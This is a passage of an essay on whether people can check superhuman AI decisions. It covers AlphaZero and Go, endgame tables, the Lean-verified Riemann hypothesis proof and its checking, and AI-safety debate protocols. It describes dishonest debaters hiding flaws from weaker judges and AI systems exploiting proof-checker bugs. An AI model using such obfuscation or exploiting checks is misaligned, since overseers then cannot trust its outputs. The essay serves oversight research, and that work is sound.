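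Even if all of the gain is real, it applies only to concepts that passed the filters. The researchers kept only concepts that another network could learn from a few examples, so the result shows that some of AlphaZero's knowledge is within human reach, but not how much, and it supports Explanatory Optimism only to that extent. One of the concepts that players failed to learn involved valuing space over material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in the first round, but rejected it in the last because of a reply that AlphaZero evaluates as harmless. Schut and colleagues suggest that this concept may need more examples.

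### Better moves in Go

The evidence from Go covers far more people. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to measure how far each move fell short of the program's own choice, which *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) calls the "Human-AI Gap". According to Scientific American, the quality of play stayed about level for 66 years and began to improve after AlphaGo's matches of 2016 and 2017. Professionals also began playing new moves earlier in the game. Before AlphaGo, new moves had on average contributed less to the quality of play than familiar ones, but afterwards they were associated with better play.

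The rise came after 66 flat years, and its timing is hard to explain without the programs. But "new" here means new to the record of human games, so a professional who copied such a move from a program would score well on both quality and novelty. Neither measure can therefore separate understanding from imitation.

Professionals certainly imitate the programs a lot. Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2026) describes players who train to reproduce a program's moves as closely as they can, even when they don't understand the reasons for them. Lee Sedol, in an MIT Technology Review interview that towforce (2026) quotes on a chess forum, compares this to copying from "an answer key" and no longer considers it art. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that Shin Jinseo's moves match the program's choice just over 37 per cent of the time. That figure doesn't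 show how much he imitates the program. He plays a different move in most positions, so he isn't reciting whole games, and where he does match the program he may have understood the move, remembered it or found it obvious.

A comment in the discussion of *How Go players disempower themselves to AI* suggests a better way to tell whether professionals have learned something general from programs. It describes chess players who memorise long computer lines and flounder as soon as the game leaves them. Researchers could therefore compare how well Go professionals play before and after a game leaves the lines that programs commonly recommend. If they still play better than their predecessors did in positions nobody could have prepared, they have learned something general. Even if they couldn't put it into words, they would have understood it by the test of using it on new cases.

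*AI Finds A Way* (2026) argues that learning from superhuman models is now easier than ever because models can justify their moves in English. A student can learn about Go from a justification that isn't faithful to how the model chose its move, as long as it helps the student find strong moves in new positions. But an auditor can't use an unfaithful justification to learn how the model reached its decision.

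### Wins with no visible plan

Endgame tables are much less encouraging. When only a few chess pieces remain, a computer can solve the game by working backwards. It lists every possible position and marks those in which Black is in checkmate. It then marks the positions where White can give mate in one move, then those where every Black move leads to one of these, and so on until no more positions can be marked. The finished table contains the result of every position and the fastest win where there is one.

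Masters used to regard rook and knight against two knights as a draw. In 1991 Lewis Stiller showed by this method that White wins most of the positions, and in 2000 Ken Thompson and Peter Karrer found a position in which the fastest forced mate takes 262 moves. A strong player can see that each move is legal but finds no plan in the sequence. For most of it, the kings and knights move without visible progress.

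Like AlphaZero's training code, the rules of chess and the backward procedure together form a short program that nobody can run in their head. A player wants a method short enough to remember and quick enough to use during a game.

Players have managed this for some endings. Masters also used to think that two bishops against a knight was generally a draw, until the tables showed that it is usually a win. At the Linares tournament in 1992, Jan Timman and Jonathan Speelman adjourned a game that could lead to this ending. *A Database as a Second* recounts that Timman prepared from published computer analysis and won. But ChessBase's *Perfect endgame play* (2015) points out that even the best players can still have trouble with queen against rook, an ending with only four pieces, especially in rapid games.

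Timman needed a reliable way to win, not the table's exact moves. The table always gives the fastest mate, but a slower win might follow a plan that people can learn. So the 262-move sequence may have no useful explanation even if the ending has one. That nobody has found such a plan so far is only weak evidence that none exists, because the ending almost never arises and few players have had a reason to study it.

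Researchers could get better evidence by hiding half of the table and having people or neural networks learn from the other half. If the moves follow a pattern they can learn, they should do well on the hidden positions. If the table held only coin flips, they would do no better than chance. A single failure would be weak evidence that no pattern exists, because the learners might have missed it. But if strong networks and dedicated players all failed, and their errors shrank only as their methods approached the size of the table, a short, usable explanation would be very unlikely.

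*On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2021) compared Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, with perfect endgame tables for three and four pieces, and measured its errors with and without search. Leela learned by playing rather than from the tables, so whatever it gets right without search must rest on patterns that carry over from one position to another. These endings are much simpler than Stiller's.

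The same reasoning suggests that endgame tables are an extreme case, because an exhaustive search can record billions of facts that have no pattern in common. A network is trained on only a tiny share of possible positions, so it has to learn general patterns to play well in the rest. People may be unable to learn some of those patterns. Decisions that depend on very long searches are more likely to resemble the tables in having no general pattern to learn.

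### New words for machine concepts

The grandmasters learned from examples alone, and Schut and colleagues admit that their descriptions may not fully capture the concepts. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people need new words for such concepts. Chess terms like "fork" and "pin" shorten explanations, as "ladder" does in Go, but AlphaZero's concepts have no names. Using the nearest human word can mislead people, as "influence" might in Go. If the word is new, people at least know that they still have to find out what it means.

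To test this, they added new words to the vocabulary of a Gemma model. For each word, they trained only the list of numbers that represents it, using pairs of answers in which one fits the intended meaning better. One word meant "varied". When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma usually said 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses gave it only about a 20 per cent chance of hitting a randomly chosen number. With the new word in the prompt, its guesses varied much more and its chances rose sharply. Another word made Gemma keep to requested lengths far more often.

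These words taught a human idea to a machine. Only one experiment tried to teach people a machine's idea, using a word for answers that Gemma rates as good. When the prompt asked for an "extremely" good answer in this sense, Gemma rated its own answers 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when the prompt asked for an "extremely not" good one. It seemed to rate effusive answers higher and refusals lower. The difference is small, and people could have learned as much by reading the answers that Gemma rated highest and lowest.

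A new word is useful only to people who can learn its meaning from a manageable number of examples. Hewitt and colleagues accept this, and say that a successful word must refer to something just beyond what the learner already understands. In a later paper, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025), they trained each of seven words on 2,100 examples, which would take a person 35 hours per word at a minute each. With ten examples in the prompt instead, Gemma did far worse, though the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did quite well. Prior knowledge probably helped Gemini, and probably also explains how grandmasters could make progress from four puzzles per concept.

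A model may also be able to describe what a new word means. Gemma could often do this for words it had learned only from examples. The researchers tested its descriptions by putting them in the prompt in place of the word. On average, the new words produced 92 per cent of the intended change in Gemma's answers, full descriptions produced 83 per cent, and the first single-word synonym Gemma gave produced 25 per cent.

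One of these synonyms was "lack", for a word that meant "in a single sentence". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median answer of another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. No English speaker would guess that both models treat "lack" as a request to be brief, so a description can pass this test and still mislead a human reader.

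If ordinary English works nearly as well as the new word, the word is mostly a convenient abbreviation. But the seven meanings, which included flattery and brevity, already had English names. The researchers also tested a meaning without one: answers that Gemini would rate as more probable than a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67 per cent of the time with a new word and 28 per cent with five examples in the prompt. This is better evidence that new words help, though again only when the learner is a machine.

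To test whether new words help people, researchers could show two groups of strong chess players the same examples of an AlphaZero concept but name it for only one group. They could then compare how well each group solves new puzzles and teaches the concept to other players. If the name made no difference, the obstacle would be the concept itself, not the lack of a word for it.

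## Accepting machine-checked proofs that nobody understands

Chess masters can't find a plan in the moves of the 262-move ending, but they accept that White can force mate because they trust the procedure that filled in the table. Mathematicians now accept some theorems on similar grounds. In November 2026 they accepted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, widely regarded as the most important problem in mathematics, even though nobody, including the mathematician who released it, could explain the proof from beginning to end.

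### How Lean checks a proof

Mathematicians write most proofs in ordinary language and leave out small steps that a trained reader can fill in. A formal proof includes every step, and Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes these steps as so basic that a computer can verify them mechanically. Lean is a programming language in which people, and now AI systems, write formal proofs. Mathlib is its shared library of definitions and theorems. A formal proof that the sum of two even numbers is even might run:

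1. a is even, so a = 2m for some whole number m.
2. b is even, so b = 2n for some whole number n.
3. Therefore a + b = 2m + 2n.
4. By the distributive law, 2m + 2n = 2(m + n).
5. So a + b is twice a whole number, which is what "even" means.

A small program called the kernel checks each step against a fixed set of rules. If step 4 had m × n in place of m + n, the kernel would reject the proof, because no rule allows that step. The check is the same whether a professor or a chatbot wrote the proof, and whether it has five steps or a billion. If every step passes, the theorem follows from Lean's axioms, the few statements it assumes without proof. People therefore have to trust the kernel, but not the proof's author.

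A bug in the kernel could cause it to accept an invalid proof, so several programmers have written their own kernels. Lean's developers (2026) host these and invite anyone to submit another. If one kernel accepts a proof and another rejects it, at least one of them has a bug.

### Seventeen million lines

The zeta function takes a complex number and returns another. Its zeros, the inputs for which it returns 0, determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that every zero has real part ½, apart from the "trivial" ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Thousands of published results assume he was right, according to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026).

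On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. It also covers a generalised version of the hypothesis for a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. The release consisted of a four-page note and 175,187 Lean files, which contain about 17 million lines of code with almost no comments. Alpöge and Claude had also drafted a prose version, but it ran past 250,000 pages and he decided not to publish it. He wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument, and he credited Claude with the decisive idea.

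Nobody could have checked this code by reading it. At an ordinary reading speed of four words a second, five seconds is enough to look over a line of 20 words or symbols. Following a line of unfamiliar mathematics takes much longer, and even a minute is probably optimistic. For someone who works 2,000 hours a year,

17,000,000 lines × 5 seconds ≈ 23,600 hours ≈ 12 years

17,000,000 lines × 1 minute ≈ 283,000 hours ≈ 142 years

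The prose version would hardly have helped, because reading 250,000 pages at an hour a page would take 125 working years. Yu and Jia had anticipated proofs on this scale in *Truth Without Comprehension* (2025). They assume that a mathematician can follow about 1,000 basic steps an hour, so a proof with a billion steps would take a million hours, or 500 working years.

### Buzzard's four questions

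Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a leading figure in formalised mathematics, explained how to judge such code in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises his four questions: whether the Lean statement means what mathematicians mean by the theorem, whether the code compiles, whether the code proves that statement, and whether the proof passes only because of a bug in the kernel. On 21 November, the communities around Lean and its library, Mathlib, answered all four questions for the Riemann proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

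A person has to judge whether the statement is right. Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. This is false in Lean, which counts 0 as a natural number, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The statement still compiles because it is well-formed. The Riemann proof used a statement already in Mathlib, which experts had carefully vetted. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll had described it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), well before Alpöge began, so nobody could have shaped it to suit his proof.

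Compiling the code turns it into the full list of steps for the kernel, and fails if something is missing. Compiling a large proof takes a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which has 13 million lines, his own machine ran out of memory. He told the company that he could make no claims about the proof until he saw it compile, and Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that the Riemann proof took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented server. Within a day, dozens of people had compiled it and obtained the same raw proof file.

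Code that compiles may still prove something other than the theorem named in its title. The author could have redefined the zeta function or added an axiom that assumes the answer somewhere in the 17 million lines. A tool called Comparator, available from Lean's package index, guards against both. A person supplies a trusted file that contains the statement with its proof left blank. Comparator then checks that the submitted theorem has the same statement and that its proof uses only permitted axioms. For the Riemann proof, volunteers wrote a trusted file that imports only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed the match.

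Bugs in the kernel are a real danger. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof", made with AI assistance, of the Collatz conjecture. (The conjecture is that if you keep halving even numbers and replacing each odd number n with 3n + 1, you always reach 1.) Lean accepted it only because its kernel mishandled one type of definition. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the developers published a fix an hour after someone reported the bug. An AI system that searches for anything the kernel will accept may well find such errors more often than people do. Volunteers therefore ran the Riemann proof through several kernels written in different programming languages. Two of these, con-leche and con-ron, come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, provided standard set theory is sound.

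The two communities declared "full confidence" in the result, and the evidence justifies that confidence. A false proof would have had to get past every one of these kernels, including the two that have themselves been proved correct. Yu and Jia raise the possibility of hardware faults, such as the one that made Intel's Pentium chip divide wrongly in 1994, but such a fault would have had to affect dozens of machines in the same way. The communities did announce their verdict early, and Maier reports that some long runs were still going the next morning, though no check had rejected the proof. On 26 November a shortened version of the proof, with the same theorem statements, passed all six kernels in a check recorded by Rubinstein (2026) in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.

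A proof that people can read isn't necessarily more reliable. On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. The mathematician Brian Conrad had already spent months on the draft. Within about eight hours of the posting, several readers who had examined it with AI models told Vakil they had found problems.

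### What a person still has to read

Once machines have checked the proof, a person only has to read the statement. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through the statement clause by clause. In words, the main line is that every complex number s with ζ(s) = 0 has real part ½, unless s is 1 or a negative even number. Four further statements and the list of axioms bring the total to about twenty lines.

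Even a text this short can hide a mistake. The zeta function has no value at 1, because it grows without limit there. But every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib's version has an arbitrary one at 1, about −0.977, which results from how Loeffler and Stoll constructed the function. Loeffler's first version of the statement did not exclude s = 1, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. If the arbitrary value had been 0, s = 1 would have counted as a zero with real part 1, and the "Riemann hypothesis" in Lean would have been trivially false. A person had to notice this, because the kernel only checks whether a proof proves the statement it is given.

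Some theorems take far more than twenty lines to state. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, including the sporadic groups, which fit into no family. In autumn 2026 the startup Axiom Math released a formal proof of this theorem. The file with the statement imports more than 250,000 lines, and about 5,600 of these contain definitions that a person would have to check. The Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, takes over 10,000 lines to state because Mathlib doesn't yet have all the concepts it needs.

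| What a person would read | Lines | Time at a minute a line |
|---|---|---|
| Statements and axioms of the Riemann proof | about 20 | 20 minutes |
| Definitions for the classification of finite simple groups | about 5,600 | 2.3 weeks |
| Statement of the Hodge conjecture | over 10,000 | more than 4 weeks |
| Riemann proof as first released | 17 million | 142 years |

Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. He thinks the best evidence that the classification is stated correctly is that Axiom's code proves it. The proof is good evidence that no definition describes the wrong group, because the real group would then be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. But if a definition covered too many groups, the statement would be weaker than the real classification and could still be proved. The statement of the Hodge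 conjecture cannot be tested this way, because nobody has proved the conjecture.

Errors in definitions could also spread. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) warn that formalising everything in a hurry would probably do lasting damage. For example, if a shared library contains a faulty definition, every later theorem that uses it will mean something its author did not intend.

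Valid Lean code can also mislead readers who don't check what it states. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced the release, on 6 October 2026, of a large collection of new results from an internal model, with Lean versions of many of the proofs. By Buzzard's count, 290 of the results come with Lean code, and in around 38 of these the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary partway through. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered more, but someone who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed that a computer had checked the main result.

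The results without Lean code were less certain from the start. OpenAI warned in its notes, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), that some of them "could have issues". Four days after the release, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported three withdrawn proofs and 14 repaired ones, though it added that repairs are normal in research at this level.

A Lean check also doesn't cover the prose that accompanies the code. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof published with OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations doesn't correspond to the written one. A reader might therefore wrongly believe that a computer had checked the written argument. The written proof may still be correct, just as Claude's schoolbook account of 36 + 59 leads to the right sum without describing how the network added.

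### Whether a proof has to give understanding

Mathematicians had a similar dispute over the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the problem to 1,936 configurations and used thousands of hours of computer time to check them. Yu and Jia recall that people at the time worried the code might contain hidden bugs, and wondered whether a truth still means anything if nobody can see why it holds.

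Later work on the four colour theorem did much more to rule out errors in the proof than to make it understandable. In the 1990s Neil Robertson and colleagues simplified the argument, but it still had 633 configurations and needed a computer. In 2005 Georges Gonthier formalised the proof in Coq, a proof assistant like Lean, so that software could check every step.

The Riemann proof arrived during a new dispute about understanding. In September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists had published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

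De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and make it part of the definition of a proof that mathematicians can grasp and share it. They argue that proofs are special because a reader can in principle go through one and see that the theorem is true without taking anybody's word for it.

Anyone with a large enough computer can rerun the Riemann check, so nobody has to take Alpöge's word either, though they do have to trust the people who wrote the kernels. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, believes results that Lean has verified, but in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) he calls doing so "basically an appeal to authority". He says he doesn't know a theorem is true until he has studied the proof and convinced himself.

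By that standard, mathematicians know much less than they usually claim to. Quanta Magazine notes that no one person had fully understood the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof covers tens of thousands of pages. Axiom reported 96 errors, all minor, in 47 of the published papers. Mathematicians had used the theorem for decades regardless. De Toffoli and Duede could reply that every part of the classification was understood by someone, whereas when the Riemann proof came out, there were parts nobody understood. This difference is real, but it concerns how much people had learned from the proof and gives no reason to doubt the theorem.

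Others expect the understanding to come later. Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, suggests that an unreadable proof may have an equivalent version that people can follow. He would look for it mainly by shortening the proof relative to a library of known concepts, for example by finding recurring arguments and stating each one once.

The Riemann proof has already shrunk in this way. Volunteers first tried deleting everything the final theorem didn't use, but that removed only about 8 per cent, and the trimmed version never compiled. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, released a complete rewrite. A compact edition has about 76,000 lines, and a readable one with explanatory notes has about 300,000. At a minute a line, the compact edition would take about eight months to read, compared with 142 years for the original. Jay estimates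 that it corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages of prose, based on the ratio of lines to pages in the original. This is probably too low, because when code is written to be as short as possible, each line tends to need more explanation.

Much of the original length also came from older mathematics. The final argument is only 6.6 per cent of the code. The rest builds the tools it needs, including many established theories that some number theorists already know but nobody had yet written in Lean.

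People have also begun to write accounts of the argument. *How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together* (2026) outlines it in three steps. First, number theory gives an upper limit on certain sums over the primes. Second, analysis shows that any zero with a real part above ½ would eventually push such a sum over the limit. Third, a symmetry of the zeta function rules out the corresponding zeros below ½. The last two steps are well understood, so nearly all the difficulty lies in establishing the limit. Rubinstein's unfinished 265-page guide to the proof, written with the help of three AI systems, reduces the limit to 13 hypotheses but doesn't prove any of them outright.

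Nobody had an outline like this for the 262-move chess ending. Whether mathematicians understand the proof will depend on whether they can use its ideas on other problems, and nobody has yet shown that they can. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years. Alpöge expects the argument to become much simpler, and plans to write it up properly and give talks.

Smaller cases suggest that this kind of work can succeed. Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* reports that in summer 2026 Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster had a Lean-verified proof about the Euler equations of fluid flow, but their language models' explanation of it was barely readable. They began working through the proof step by step and rewriting it for other researchers. A post relayed by theHigherGeometer (2026) describes someone who asked Claude for a better-written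 version of one of OpenAI's papers and got one.

Yu and Jia are less hopeful. They cite results in proof theory showing that some proofs can't be made much shorter within a given system, and they suspect that AI systems often produce proofs with little structure that would help to shorten them. The Riemann proof doesn't fit that suspicion, since it shrank by a factor of more than 200 in five days. But the four-colour theorem shows that a proof can remain hard to simplify for decades, so mathematicians can't count on getting a readable version of every machine-made proof.

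### Why other decisions are harder to check this way

This method works because mathematicians agree on the axioms and rules of inference before the checking starts, and can state exactly what they want to prove. The statement is usually far shorter than the proof, so people can read the statement and leave the proof to a machine. The proof doesn't depend on measurements, and anyone can repeat the check as often as they like before relying on the result. Friedman recalls that Descartes wanted to doubt everything he could, but thought this impractical for most worldly matters because we know the world through senses that might deceive us. Mathematicians can doubt this thoroughly because they study abstract objects.

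A formal proof could establish that a hospital's software never prescribes a patient more than four grams of paracetamol a day. It couldn't establish that her recorded weight is correct, or that the drug will help her more than it harms her. The last point depends on evidence from other patients and on how much she minds the side effects. Even after the treatment, nobody can observe how she would have done without it.

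In war, an enemy may deliberately feed false data to the sensors, and a valid proof from false data can lead to a disastrous conclusion. A commander may also have only minutes to decide, and can't publish the plan for dozens of strangers to test overnight. Unlike the three papers OpenAI withdrew, an air strike can't be undone.

For public policy, the difficulty begins with stating what is to be proved. Even the Hodge conjecture, whose meaning mathematicians agree on, takes more than 10,000 lines to state formally. People who want a fair benefits system don't agree on what "fair" means, so choosing one definition to formalise would already decide much of the argument. A government could still prove useful things about parts of a policy, such as that a benefits formula never pays anyone less than a set minimum, but the proof wouldn't show that the minimum is enough to live on.

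## Whether a weaker judge can check a stronger system

A proof in Lean is one kind of certificate, and a solved Sudoku is a simpler one. A person can check the Sudoku by confirming that every row, column and box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once, and that the printed clues are unchanged. This takes a few minutes, however hard the puzzle was and whoever solved it. An AI decision can be beyond every human auditor only if it has no certificate that a person could check in a similar way.

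### Claims with no known short certificate

A completed grid proves that a Sudoku has a solution, but nobody knows an equally short way to prove that a misprinted Sudoku has none. It is harder still to prove that a chess move is the best possible, because the proof must cover every reply, every answer to each reply and every alternative move. If Black's replies are forced, a single line of play can be enough evidence. But if Black has 30 possible replies each time, a plan that answers five Black moves has 30⁵ branches, or about 24 million. An endgame table covers all the branches, but only for positions with a few pieces.

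Complexity theorists classify problems by how the time or memory they require grows with the size of the input, n. P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n². NP contains those for which every "yes" answer has a certificate that a computer can check that quickly, and coNP contains those for which every "no" answer has one. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, however long it takes.

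| Claim, for boards of any size | Short certificate in every case? |
|---|---|
| This Sudoku has a solution | Yes, the completed grid |
| This Sudoku has no solution | Only if NP = coNP |
| White can force a win, in chess with a limit on the number of moves | Only if NP = PSPACE |

Most researchers expect both equations to be false, but nobody has proved it. Nobody has proved whether P equals NP, either. If it does, a computer could solve any Sudoku quickly, and the first two claims would need no certificate.

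Many results about how long a search must take relied on a stronger assumption than this, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, grows exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, as Aaronson (2026) mentions in *Podcast about the Topic*, so those results no longer give a reason to think the problems they cover are hard. The refutation doesn't make 3-SAT easy, because the time needed to solve it could still grow faster than every fixed power of the number of variables.

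Even a proof that NP differs from PSPACE wouldn't show that a particular decision is uncheckable. It would mean that, as boards grow, some positions have no short certificate. An ordinary chessboard is fixed at 64 squares, so a given move on it may still have a short certificate that nobody has found.

### Checking by random questions

A checker who can ask questions can often do without a certificate. In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weak checker of a claim, and the checker asks questions that depend on random numbers. Take the formula

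g(x, y) = 3x + y + 2xy

and suppose the prover claims that its values add up to 12 when x and y each take the values 0 and 1. The true total is 0 + 3 + 1 + 6 = 10. The checker can expose the lie without adding up the four values:

1. She asks for g(x, 0) + g(x, 1) as a formula in x. The honest answer is 8x + 1, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 10. To defend 12, the prover sends 8x + 2 instead.
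2. She picks a random x, say 7. The prover's formula gives 58, so the prover must now defend the claim that g(7, 0) + g(7, 1) = 58.
3. She asks for g(7, y) as a formula in y. The honest answer, 15y + 21, would give a sum of 57, so the prover sends 14y + 22.
4. She picks a random y, say 4. The prover's formula gives 78. She works out g(7, 4) herself and gets 81.

She accepts a false total only if one of her random numbers falls where a false line crosses the true one. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so if she picks from a million numbers, the chance of this is at most one in a million per round. With 30 variables, the sum has more than a billion terms, but she needs only 30 rounds and one calculation of g to check it, and her chance of accepting a false total is at most 30 in a million.

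In 1992 Adi Shamir used a more elaborate version of this method to prove that a fast checker can verify the answer to any problem in PSPACE. That includes the claim about forced wins in the table. But the method works only if the checker can calculate g at values like 7, which were not part of the original question. If x records whether an applicant missed a payment, and g is a loan officer's verdict, nobody can say what the verdict would be at x = 7. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that Shamir's theorem is false for computations that use a "black box" such as human judgement.

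Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, cite a proof that no interactive proof works for every computation of this kind. If a conclusion depends on 10,000 human judgements and a single error could reverse it, the checker has to go through all 10,000. Part of the method still works if the conclusion changes only when at least 5 per cent of the judgements are wrong. If that many are wrong, a random sample of 90 has less than a 1 per cent chance of containing no errors, even if there are ten million judgements. Chen and colleagues add steps that stop the prover from cheating in how the judgements are combined.

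They argue that this robustness is natural to expect, since people make mistakes and a conclusion that depends on a single answer means little. That is reasonable for a survey but less so for a contract. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that a misplaced comma in a contract has cost companies and governments millions.

### Two AIs and a judge

A rival AI can search an answer for flaws when a human checker can't. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems on a game between two models. Both models answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

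One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. Asked for the count in each half, she says 15 up to 50 and 11 above it. Bob disputes the second count, which should be 10. Alice then splits that half, and Bob again disputes a false count. After at most seven splits, Alice is defending a claim about a single number, such as that 91 is prime, and the judge can see that 91 = 7 × 13. A count up to a trillion would take about 40 splits. The judge only has to confirm that Alice's numbers add up at each split and then check one case.

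Debate doesn't require a formula that makes sense at x = 7, so a human can make the final check. For instance, a novice can't evaluate a move by AlphaZero, but can watch two copies of the program play out the game and count the score. Because the players are strong but not perfect, one game gives evidence about the move but not a proof. In theory, debate between perfect players could settle any problem in PSPACE.

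The judge may not even need to understand the subject. In another example from Irving and colleagues, two AIs argue about a proof thousands of pages long until their disagreement narrows to a single inference. The inference involves "free functors" and "left adjoints", but someone who knows neither term could still see whether the conclusion follows from statements both sides accept.

In a first experiment, Irving and colleagues trained a small neural network as the judge. It correctly identified 59.4 per cent of handwritten digits from six randomly chosen pixels. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing the pixels, its accuracy rose to 88.9 per cent. The debaters couldn't lie about a pixel, and the dishonest one had to name its false digit in advance. Without the requirement to name the digit, accuracy was 74.4 per cent.

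The 2018 theory allowed the debaters unlimited computing power. In the prime example, Bob may have to count the primes in half a trillion numbers to know which half is wrong. Doubly-efficient debate, the 2023 protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, removes this assumption. Alice writes out her argument step by step, Bob points to a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge rules on that step. The honest side can always win with a feasible amount of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is, so for a legal contract, a person would read a fixed number of sentences. These guarantees apply only if the models can write an argument that people could in principle check in full.

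Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count how many bits the judge has to read. For a computation of s elementary steps, the answer is at most

log₂(s) + 3

In a computation of a billion steps, it takes about 30 bits to identify the step Bob is pointing to, and three more to give that step's output and its two inputs. At the typist's 10 bits per second, a person could read this in about three seconds. Judging whether a clause is fair takes longer than judging whether a logic gate worked. Still, the result rules out the simplest bandwidth argument, that people can't check a long computation because they can't read all of it.

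### Flaws that nobody can find

An honest debater can only point out an error if he can find it. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people as debaters and judges, and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal flaw that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated-argument problem and had no solution at the time.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a number several hundred digits long that is the product of two large primes. Alice says the number is prime. She divides the possible factors into, say, 100 ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Both debaters can run a quick test showing that the number isn't prime, so Bob knows that at least one of Alice's claims about the ranges is false. But the test doesn't reveal the factors,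 and no known method could find them in a reasonable time. Bob has to guess which range contains a factor, and he will probably guess wrong and lose. In this case he could show the judge the test, if the rules allowed it. The problem is serious when a debater has good reason to think an argument fails but has no evidence that the judge could check directly.

Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by making Alice write out her whole argument. She couldn't list every possible factor of such a number, so she couldn't make the argument. But this also rules out honest arguments that are too long to write out. Writing out the full argument for a large software change would mean documenting how and why every part works.

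In prover-estimator debate, Bob gives a probability for each of Alice's claims instead of having to find the false one. Alice must then say which probability is wrong and in which direction. For the 100 ranges, Bob can answer that exactly one contains a factor and that each has a 1 per cent chance of being that range. Together, these estimates imply that Alice's overall claim is false. She doesn't know where the factor is either, so she can't name an estimate that is badly wrong and gets almost no reward.

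Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees for this protocol. An honest Alice can win if she can answer every question her argument raises and if the argument is "stable", meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts change the conclusion only slightly. An honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice even when her argument is unstable, and he needs not much more computing power than she has. The computation Bob's method requires grows exponentially with the number of claims in each round, so in practice Alice would have to use far fewer than 100. The current version of the paper, from July 2026, corrects an error in the main theorem caused by an earlier definition of stability.

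The stability requirement excludes many arguments that people would want to use. A proof with a thousand steps fails if any step does, so Alice might lose with a correct proof if Bob expressed a little doubt about each step. This is a cautious error, since the protocol rejects a good argument rather than accepting a bad one. An argument based on many studies can be fairly stable. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a quarter of those would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared.

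Chen and colleagues' spot checks have a similar weakness. Both methods work well when many pieces of evidence support a conclusion, but badly when the conclusion depends on one detail that is hard to find, such as a fault in a large program.

### Experiments with weaker judges

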